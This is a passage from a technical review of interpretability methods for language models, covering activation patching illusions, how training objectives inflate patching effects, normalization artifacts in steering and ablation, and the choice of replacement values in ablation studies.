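The idea of a null space can be extended from one matrix to any later computation. A vector is in the behavioral null space if adding it never changes that computation's result for the inputs under study. A change can be harmless without being in a matrix's null space. Suppose a later layer uses only the sign of the second coordinate, and natural states include (1, 2) and (4, 8). Patching the second coordinate of the first state into the second state gives (4, 2). That combination may never occur naturally, but its second coordinate is still positive, so the output does not change.

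Grant and colleagues argue that no fixed list of harmless divergences can exist, because whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. The edited case 1 would satisfy a developer who only needs class A in contexts where c stays below 0.75, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know how the network recognizes class A.

### A direction that creates its own pathway

A null space can play a more troublesome part when an edit combines a direction inside it with one outside it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for subspace patching, which copies only the part of an activation along a chosen direction v. If h comes from the current input and h′ from another one, and v has length 1, the patched activation is

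h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Makelov and colleagues describe a small network that turns an input x into the hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal reaches the output through h₃. They call the h₁ direction causally disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it, and h₂ dormant because it would affect the output but is always 0.

With x = 1, patching h₃ from x′ = 5 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve h₃, also gives 5. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁, and the patch adds half of that difference to h₁ and half to h₂. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output ignores h₁, so the whole effect comes through h₂, which natural inputs never change. A researcher who looked only at the output could not tell this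 direction from h₃.

Something similar can happen without a silent unit. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ and h₂ cancel because they are always equal on natural inputs. Copying only h₂ from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1. The first state also gives −1, but there the value comes from h₃ and h₄. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models unless the inputs vary in only a few directions.

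Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere together and John then gives something to someone. The next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name position to avoid, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. They had found no significant role for the MLPs. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that carries the signal. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended.

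They patched between sentences that had the two names in opposite positions, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured the fall in the logit difference, which is the log odds of the correct name over the wrong one. A fall of 100 percent makes the two names equally likely.

| What the patch copied | Fall in the logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
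| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Copying one direction of the MLP activation halved the model's preference for the right name, while copying the entire activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased that preference. Most of the effect of copying the one direction depended on a component that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. That matrix turns 3,072 hidden values into 768, so its null space, where directions don't affect the MLP's output, has at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions. The patch also comes after the GELU, so it can push hidden values below −0.17, the GELU's minimum.

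Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which cannot have learned anything about names. This is probably their most persuasive evidence that a patch can succeed without locating information the model uses.

They consider patches to the residual stream safer, because everything the model computes at a token passes through it. They found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that all later components ignore. When they removed the part of their learned direction that the three most important attention heads for the task ignore, the direction kept nearly all of its effect, which still measured 127.5 percent.

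In GPT-2 XL, they also found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and this effect also disappeared without the null-space part. They proved that such patches are closely related to small edits of the MLP's weights. This may explain an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that editing layers where the model did not appear to store a fact could still change that fact.

### Is it an illusion?

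Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations have no reason to avoid the null space of the next matrix. A direction that genuinely carries a concept will therefore usually have a component in that null space, so they don't consider finding one a sign that something is wrong.

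They also argue that the test of removing the null-space part rejects good directions. In the small network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues treat as correct. Without its null-space part it becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector gives an output of 1.8, compared with 5 for the full patch, and the direction keeps only 20 percent of its effect.

This figure comes from using the remaining vector at its shortened length of about 0.45. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, and rescaling the vector to that length gives the full output of 5. (Rescaling closes the gap, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the gap larger.) The test still cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, because the illusory direction leaves the same vector after removal and rescaling, so it also keeps its full effect and passes. This happens because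 the network has only one output. The MLP in GPT-2 Small has 768, so the test does not have this problem there.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, compared with about 85 percent in their own work with DAS, and they read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The logit difference can also fall sharply without changing the answer. For example, it falls by half if an edit lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025.

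Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this complaint. They noted that several components usually share a task, so one component that removes half the preference matters even if it flips few answers. GPT-2 Small's preference here is strong, with average odds of about 33 to 1, so the fall was substantial.

For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer. The experiment on names avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

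The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their small network are arbitrary, since rotating its hidden coordinates swaps the illusory and correct directions. But they argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate components. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). That version adds that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

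Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure. That reasonably describes what a network could do under an edit, but it doesn't show what the network does when unedited. On that question, the −8 percent result from patching the whole MLP is hard to dismiss.

### How training objectives inflate an effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, generalize the comparison between the effect of a learned direction and the effect of copying the whole activation. Copying requires no training and transfers everything the model computed at that location. If the learned direction has a larger effect, they ask whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the training objective.

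To a first approximation, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

(w·d)(d·Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the two natural activations and w is the direction in which the output rises fastest. Patching the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ. When an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back, and an objective that rewards larger effects will favor such parts.

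In Makelov's small network, with inputs 1 and 5, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1). Patching the whole state raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Patching along the illusory direction has the same effect, so the size of the effect can't be used to identify that direction as illusory. Patching along the direction halfway between w and Δ raises the output by about 8.3. Training a method for the largest effect would therefore lead to that direction and a measured effect about twice what the network produces by itself.

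These edits are not unusually large. Patching along one direction copies only part of Δ, so the edit can never be longer than the natural difference between the two activations. In the example, Δ has length 5.66, the illusory edit 2.83 and the edit with the largest effect 4.59, so both edits would pass a check on size.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first looked at the last layer's output at the final token, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS with its usual cross-entropy objective, which rewards a higher probability for the intended answer, exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Each model's median was between 1.64 and 3 times the effect of copying the whole activation. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input,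 it typically came within 3 percent. Both versions started from the same directions, so most of the excess came from the objective.

In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 of them, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole activation, alone or together with one other region, had no significant positive effect. The median size of these changes was 4 percent of the effect of replacing the input, but about one in ten exceeded 43 percent.

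Much of the excess came from changes in attention weights. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their unedited values, 58 percent of the excess disappeared, while whole-activation patching kept 90 percent of its effect. If a head gives a token a weight of 0.01, raising the token's score by about 4.6 increases the weight to roughly one half, so a token that had almost no effect on the head's output now dominates it. Adding a learned direction can raise the score this much even when copying the whole activation leaves it almost unchanged. The softmax outputs all stay within their valid range, so checking them against the function's limits would not detect the problem.

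A direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation is not necessarily illusory. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated had an effect of 140.7 percent, compared with 123.6 percent for the whole activation, and it passed their other tests. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether such effects are illusions or latent structure, and argue only that a larger learned effect is not, by itself, stronger evidence.

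Their measurements cover patching in models without instruction tuning, so the numbers do not carry over to steering or ablation. They also suggest, but have not tested, that an edit trained to remove a behavior might suppress it through a route the model does not normally use and leave the model's own route intact. This possibility matters for removing dangerous capabilities.

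## Normalization layers and the size of an edit

Normalization layers rescale every activation to a standard size, so an edit that changes an activation's length also changes the strength of the parts it left alone. Lengthening the activation weakens those parts, and shortening it amplifies them.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b

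Here μ is the mean of the activation's d coordinates and σ is their standard deviation. The gain g and the bias b are vectors learned in training, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 use a simpler version, RMSNorm, whose consequences for steering are the starting point of Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x/RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

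RMS(x) is the activation's length divided by √d, so x/RMS(x) always has length √d. For example, x = (1, 1, 7, 7) has length 10 and an RMS of 5. Before the gain, RMSNorm gives (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4), which has length √4 = 2. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 4 and divides by the standard deviation of 3, giving (−1, −1, 1, 1), which also has length 2. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 coordinates, so their length after normalization and before the gain is always 48. They therefore lie on a sphere, which the gain stretches into an ellipsoid that is the same for every input.

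An edit made after the division can move the activation off the sphere. Adding 3 to the first coordinate of (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4) gives (3.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4), which has length 3.77. RMSNorm can't produce this vector from any input. The corresponding edit before the division is to add 15, since the divisor was 5. The activation becomes (16, 1, 7, 7), its RMS rises to 9.42, and the output is (1.70, 0.11, 0.74, 0.74). RMSNorm can produce this output, which has the usual length of 2, but the three coordinates that the researcher didn't edit have fallen to about half their former values.

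### How a long steering vector weakens everything else

Suppose an activation x has length r, and a researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length α. The new length is √(r² + α²). RMSNorm used to multiply x by √d/r and now multiplies it by √d/√(r² + α²), so everything that was in x reaches the next component multiplied by

r/√(r² + α²)

For an activation of length 100, this gives:

| Length of the added vector | New length | Everything else multiplied by | Change of direction |
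|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 112 | 0.89 | 27° |
| 100 | 141 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 300 | 316 | 0.32 | 72° |

If the activation also encodes a date from the prompt, then at α = 300 the next layer receives about a third of the usual signal for that date. This reduction would be the same whether the added vector represents politeness or points in a random perpendicular direction, so it is an artifact. Steering with random vectors of the same length can help to estimate it.

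When the added vector is not perpendicular to x, the new length is √(r² + α² + 2αrc), where c is the cosine similarity between them. With r = α = 100, a cosine of 0.5 gives a length of 173, so normalization shrinks the components perpendicular to the steering vector to 0.58 of their unedited size. A cosine of −0.5 leaves the length at 100, so those components don't shrink. Steering toward a behavior and steering away from it can therefore shrink the other components by different amounts at the same strength.

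The factor depends on α/r, and the activation's length r varies a great deal, tending to grow from layer to layer. For example, adding a vector of length 50 would multiply the other components by 0.37 in an early layer where r is 20, but by 0.97 in a late layer where r is 200. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the strength as a fraction of each activation's length, from 0 to 1. Even at the maximum strength of 1, a perpendicular vector leaves the other components at 71 percent of their original size.

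*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) instead measures the edit afterwards, dividing the length of the change by the length of the original activation. Many of the settings that worked had modest ratios, and large ratios more often accompanied unstable or degenerate text. But the ratio combines changes in length and direction, which normalization treats differently. Doubling an activation's length without turning it gives a ratio of 1, and so does turning it by 60 degrees without changing its length. After normalization, the first edit leaves the next layer's input unchanged, while the second changes it considerably.

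### Later layers lose weight too

The next layer would not notice a doubling, but the length still matters further on. In a typical transformer, each layer makes two additions to the residual stream:

h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← h + MLP(Norm(h))

Both additions depend on the normalized stream, so they do not grow when the stream grows. If an MLP adds a perpendicular vector of length 30 to a stream of length 100, it turns the stream by 17 degrees. If an edit has stretched the stream to a length of 316, the same addition turns it by only 5 degrees.

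This effect has an exact description. Suppose an edit multiplies the stream h by β and does nothing else. The next component computes the same output a as before, because normalization removes β. The stream is then βh + a, which equals β(h + a/β). The same reasoning applies to every later component, so making an activation β times longer is equivalent to leaving its length alone and dividing everything that later layers add at that token by β. (The equivalence ignores the tiny constant that real models include in the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.)

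Adding a perpendicular vector of length 300 to an activation of length 100 therefore turns the activation by 72 degrees and reduces the weight of all later additions to 32 percent of normal. If a later MLP supplies a fact needed for the answer, that fact has less influence on the output, even if the MLP still retrieves it correctly.

The first kind of damage can lessen in later layers. If those layers kept adding their normal outputs, and these brought the original part of the stream to a length of 400, a steering vector of length 300 would still leave that part at 0.8 times its usual size after normalization. But later layers receive a diluted input, so their outputs may change.

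### Ablation amplifies what remains

Removing part of an activation causes the next normalization layer to amplify the rest. Suppose an activation of length 100 consists of two perpendicular parts with lengths 60 and 80. If a researcher removes the part of length 60, the remaining length is 80, and after normalization, later layers receive the remaining part at 100/80 = 1.25 times the strength it would have had without the edit.

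The amplification also depends on the angle between the removed part and the rest of the activation. Removing a part of length 10 that is perpendicular to the rest of an activation of length 100 amplifies the remainder by only half a percent. But if a component's output of length 10 points in the same direction as the rest, removing it leaves a length of 90 and amplifies the remainder by 11 percent.

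Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that this amplification partly hides the damage from ablating attention heads. A head's direct effect is how much its output by itself raises the logit, or score, of the correct next token. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, something later in the model has offset the other 0.3. Researchers call this self-repair.

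For a head whose output goes straight to the final LayerNorm, they derived the change exactly. Let S be the divisor before the ablation, S′ the divisor after it, and ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term comes from amplifying everything else that supports the token. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2 percent amplification offsets more than a third of the loss. At a ratio of 1.06, the logit would rise slightly, making the ablation appear to have helped.

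Rushing and Nanda found that setting an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been pushing that logit up. Attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer of this small model, so only the final LayerNorm comes after a last-layer head, and no other component could have compensated.

They measured S/S′ for another head in the same layer, on the 2 percent of a million tokens where its direct effect was largest:

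| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which S/S′ exceeded 1 |
|---|---|
| Output from unrelated text | 90.66% |
| Average output | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

Their explanation is that components often write in similar directions, especially when several of them promote the same next token, so removing one component's output shortens the residual stream vector. Replacing it with the component's output on unrelated text restores some of the length, but that output is unlikely to point in a similar direction to the others.

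The researchers chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages do not describe heads in general. For one head in GPT-2 Small, the three replacements changed the divisor by similar amounts. Across several models, LayerNorm offset roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head mattered most. Rushing and Nanda treat this number as rough because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100 percent to get a usable average. In some places they call it 30 percent of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

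"Repair" overstates what this mechanism does, because rescaling at the final layer restores none of the information that the head carried. It multiplies the contributions to all tokens' logits by the same number, which raises the correct token's logit if it was positive but also widens the lead of whichever token is ahead, even a wrong one.

### What happens when normalization is frozen

Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing LayerNorm during the experiment. To freeze it, a researcher records every divisor in an unedited run and reuses them in the edited run.

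In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this control to check whether apparent backup heads are a product of rescaling. They tested GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John, where three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for the right name. Setting all three to zero lowered the logit difference between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Earlier research had identified eight other heads that contribute more when these three are removed.

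Gong and colleagues ablated each of the remaining 141 heads twice, once with the three main heads working and once without them. They then ranked the heads by how much larger the effect was without the main heads. They scored the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

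| Normalization | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.941 |
| Divisors frozen | 0.983 |
| Divisors and means frozen | 0.978 |

Freezing the rescaling made the backups easier to find, whereas it should have made them harder to find if rescaling had created the backup signal. The documented backups kept 81 percent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, because rescaling had been adding a little to their apparent importance.

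The result comes from one well-studied task in one small model. An AUC measures only the order of the heads, so it doesn't measure how much of the preserved preference for the right name comes from the backups and how much from rescaling. The result fits Rushing and Nanda's view that normalization accounts for only part of self-repair, and that changes in later heads and MLPs are among the other explanations.

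Freezing the divisor still gives later layers out-of-range inputs. If an ablation shortens an activation from 100 to 80, the normalized activation has only 80 percent of its usual length. If a steering vector lengthens the original activation from 100 to 316, the normalized activation has more than three times its usual length. RMSNorm never produces either length on natural text. A frozen run is nevertheless useful for separating the effect of rescaling from other effects.

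### Rotating an activation instead of adding to it

Some steering methods avoid changes in length by rotating the activation. Vu and Nguyen choose a plane with two perpendicular directions of length 1. The first, b₁, is the feature direction, and the second, b₂, reflects how estimates of that direction vary between layers. To turn an activation by an angle θ within this plane, they multiply it by

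R = I − (b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ) + [b₁ b₂] R_θ [b₁ b₂]ᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and R_θ is the two-dimensional rotation matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). The middle term removes the part of the activation that lies in the plane, and the last term adds that part back, rotated by θ.

In practice they usually want every activation to end up at the same angle, whatever its starting angle. If p is the part of x that lies in the plane, the formula becomes

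x′ = x − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

If x = (3, 4, 12) and the plane is the first two coordinates, the part of x in the plane is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. With θ = 0, the result is (5, 0, 12), which has length 13, the same as x.

Both formulas preserve length exactly. Dang and Ngo (2026) argue in *Selective Steering* that the second does not, but their proof shows only that x′ can differ from x when θ is 0. Two different vectors can have the same length, as the example illustrates. Because θ is the final angle and not the amount of turning, setting it to 0 need not leave the activation unchanged. Dang and Ngo's method uses the matrix R, and only in layers where the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts lie on opposite sides of zero along the feature direction. If their method works better, the reason must be the choice of layers or the way they set the angle, not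 length preservation.

A rotation in a fixed plane leaves the part of the activation outside the plane unchanged, and normalization does not weaken that part either. In the example, the third coordinate stays at 12. However, the edit can never put more than ‖p‖ along the feature direction. For an activation of length 100 pointing in a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, ‖p‖ would typically be about 3. Natural activations are not random and may have much more in the plane, but the strength of the edit still depends on how much was already there.

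An edit that preserves length can also produce a vector that the normalization layer could not output. Vu and Nguyen rotate activations after the gain is applied, where the layer's possible outputs lie on an ellipsoid. For example, in two dimensions with a gain of (1, 3), RMSNorm can output (1.41, 0) and (0, 4.24). Rotating the first by 90 degrees gives (0, 1.41), which has the same length but which the layer cannot output.

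### Does keeping the length fixed help?

Keeping an activation's length fixed during an edit preserves the relative weight of later layers' additions to the residual stream. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) gives a common rationale for preserving length, which is that later computations assume activations of a certain scale. That rationale can't apply to the next component because, as Vu and Nguyen point out, normalization discards the length, so adding a vector to the residual stream already amounts to a rotation in the plane of the activation and that vector.

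Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether that is worth preserving. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They edited each model's residual stream at one layer, three-quarters of the way through the model.

To find where the models represent these concepts, they first trained simple linear classifiers on the full activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on length alone. For positive and negative film reviews from one dataset, the accuracies in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were 92.5, 92.4 and 53.4 percent. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and length alone never did better than 57.9 percent. A linear classifier trained only on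 length would miss a concept that makes activations either unusually long or unusually short, but length could add little because the classifiers already did well without it.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a similar result for replacing a state with one that helps the model solve a task directly. Accuracy depended much more on the new state's direction than on its length, and dropped only when the researchers shrank the new state to a quarter of its original length. By the equivalence above, shrinking it this much makes everything later layers add at that token four times as influential, which could easily override the edit.

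Aparin and Gaintseva then varied direction and length separately. Let s be the concept direction, r the activation's original length, and u the direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to s, with s and u both of length 1. The edited activation is

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)u)

γ is the cosine similarity between the edited activation and the concept, and β changes the length. With β = 1, this is a rotation that preserves length, in a plane that differs from token to token. They measured the change in task performance and the perplexity on ordinary text, where higher perplexity means worse prediction. The perplexities below are multiples of the unsteered model's, and the task gains are in percentage points.

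| γ | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1 | Task gain, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20 percent longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, which is good evidence that the original length is not always the safest choice. But perplexity was still 83.5 times normal, so the model was badly broken, and its task gain was smaller than at γ = 0.3. Length made almost no difference at the strengths someone would want to use.

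Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information alongside the concept. The simplest version of this explanation is hard to accept because, after normalization, the next component receives the same input whatever β is. With β = 1.2, the edited model is equivalent to one in which the activation keeps its length and every later addition is multiplied by 0.83. So the model does better either because the information already in the stream benefits when less is added to it, or because the later layers respond badly to an unusual input and their output now has less weight. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

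Another of their comparisons makes the role of length less clear. When they added the same vector to every token's activation, perplexity was similar whether or not they then restored the original length. Rotating every activation by the same angle also preserved length, but at high strengths it raised perplexity much more than adding a fixed vector and restoring the length. The researchers attribute this to how the edit is distributed across tokens. In Llama and Qwen models, for example, the first token's activation is often far longer than the others, so adding a fixed vector barely changes its direction, while rotating by a fixed angle turns it as far as the rest.

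The damage from an edit depends on more than the activation's length and its angle to the concept. When Aparin and Gaintseva kept both constant and rotated the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), perplexity rose by a further 22 to 23 percent on average.

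## What to put in place of an ablated component

A transformer's later layers always take in a vector of fixed size, so every ablation replaces the component's output with some value. Even leaving an attention head out of the residual stream's sum is the same as adding zeros for its output. The choice of value affects how much of the measured damage comes from spoofing.

Suppose a unit outputs −4 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 6 when it is plural, and the two cases are equally common. Its average output is 1, but it never outputs 1 or 0. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) show a real unit like this from the language model RoBERTa. Its values have two peaks, neither at zero. But most units in the attention layers they studied had values centered on zero.

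### Five kinds of replacement

| Method | What it inserts | Value in the example | Does the value occur naturally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 | No |
| Mean ablation | The average output over a dataset | 1 | No |
| Resample ablation | The output on another input, picked at random | −4 or 6 | Yes, but it may clash with the rest of the activation |
| Gaussian noise | The original output plus random noise | −4 or 6, plus noise | Rarely, if the noise is strong |
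| Optimal ablation | The constant that harms predictions least | Could be any number | Not necessarily |

Gaussian noise is the only one of these methods that keeps some of what the unit computed from the current input. Meng and colleagues used it to hide the subject of factual prompts, with three times the natural standard deviation. In the example, the noise would then have a standard deviation of 15, and about three-quarters of the noisy values would be out of range (below −4 or above 6), many of them far outside. Some information would remain, because guessing "plural" whenever the value exceeds 1 would still be right 63 percent of the time.

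Mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the dataset, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. If every sentence in the dataset has a plural subject, and a unit that encodes the subject's number always outputs 6, both methods replace 6 with 6 and change nothing. Zero ablation would replace it with 0.

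Zero can be a safer replacement than the mean. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated growing numbers of feature maps (grids of units that detect one pattern across an image) in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Setting the maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. The likely reason is that these networks used ReLU. A ReLU unit that outputs 0 on nine images and 10 on the tenth has a mean of 1, which it never produces, while 0 is its usual value. By the same reasoning, zero is a more natural choice for a sparse dictionary's features than for an attention head. Those features include the biology features that researchers suppress to remove hazardous knowledge.

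Pochinkov and colleagues replaced the outputs of a random half of the attention units in four models. They tested setting each unit to its most common value, which they call peak ablation, against setting it to its mean or to zero. In Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1 percent to 51.3 percent with peak ablation, 49.7 percent with the mean and 48.0 percent with zero. In an image model, the three methods were indistinguishable. With resampling, Mistral's accuracy fell to 18 to 27 percent, but the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Resampling from ordinary text might do much better.

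### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson propose choosing the replacement by its effect on the model's predictions:

a* = the constant a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the model's usual prediction for input x, M(x, a) is its prediction when the component outputs a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. Gradient descent adjusts a, starting from the component's mean output.

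No replacement that ignores the input does less damage on average than the best constant. Suppose inserting −4 everywhere raises the loss by 0.8 and inserting 6 everywhere raises it by 1.4. If resampling inserts each value half the time, it raises the loss by 1.1 on average. The best constant raises it by at most 0.8, because −4 is one of the candidates. Any random replacement that ignores the input is a mixture of constants, so its average damage is at least that of the best constant in the mixture.

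Comparing zero ablation with the best constant replacement separates the effect of deletion from that of spoofing. If zero ablation raises the loss by 2.0 and the best constant raises it by 0.5, the other 1.5 comes from spoofing, because both methods delete the same information.

Li and Janson measured this for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small, on the sentences in which John gives something to Mary. They also tested counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with the output it produces when the names in the sentence are changed at random. This replacement keeps some information about the input, but it causes fewer clashes because most of the sentence stays the same.

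| Method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, using a better constant removes 89 percent of the damage from zero ablation and 67 percent of the damage from mean ablation. Many components probably matter little to this task, so the shares could be different for the few that matter a lot. The weak rank correlation for zero ablation suggests that it also ranks components in the wrong order. A list of "most important heads" made with zero ablation may partly reflect how badly later layers handle a zero from each head.

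The choice of replacement also affects where researchers locate stored facts. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson hid the subject of a factual prompt, then restored the original outputs of five neighboring attention layers at the last token. When they hid the subject with an optimal constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability of the right answer. When they used Gaussian noise, no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2 percent. Groups centered on layers 15 to 23, which seem unimportant, recovered an average of 1.7 percent with the constant and 7.0 percent with noise, so noise made it harder to tell which layers matter.

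Optimal ablation minimizes damage but doesn't guarantee that the constant stays in range. The best constant for the singular-plural unit might be 2.5 or 40. There may also be no neutral value. If later layers treat everything above 1 as plural and everything below 1 as singular, any constant will give them the wrong information for about half the sentences. Li and Janson acknowledge this limit, and also that the search could activate a dormant mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. They think models are unlikely to have many of those, since redundancy wastes capacity. That seems optimistic given how easily trained directions can activate hidden pathways, especially when the search adjusts hundreds of constants at once.

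### What happens to circuits

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is supposed to be enough to perform a task. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the model's performance remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation at specific token positions and reported 87 percent faithfulness for their circuit for the sentences about Mary and John.

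Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes. Resampling gave lower scores than using the mean, and ablating at every token position also lowered scores. Ablating single connections, where only one later component receives the replacement, gave higher scores than ablating whole components. The version closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described had a median well over 100 percent, so the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence, and many sentences matched poorly even when the average was good.

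Another of their cases shows why the replacement matters. Pythia 2.8B can name which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it got 33 percent right, the same as guessing. When they resampled from prompts about athletes in other sports, it got 0 percent, because the inserted activations specified a wrong sport. A circuit tested by resampling therefore has to overcome false information, not just work without the removed information as it would under mean ablation.

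The correct circuit can even depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. Researchers had compiled it from a program, so they knew its algorithm exactly. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and resampling leaves it intact, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Three circuit-finding algorithms that relied on resampling appeared to fall short when earlier researchers tested them against the zero-ablation circuit, but all three matched the resampling circuit perfectly.

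For language models, the choice of replacement depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only explain how the model picks between names. This advice about scope is sensible, but it doesn't address the spoofing that zero ablation adds.

With 1,000 connections kept, the circuits that Li and Janson found for the same sentences using optimal ablation had 62 percent lower loss than those found using mean ablation and 88 percent lower than those found using resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand also compared better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of equal size had 29 percent lower loss. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the handmade one had 84 to 85 percent lower loss than it did.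 Li and Janson take this as a sign that those methods had penalized a good circuit for spoofing.

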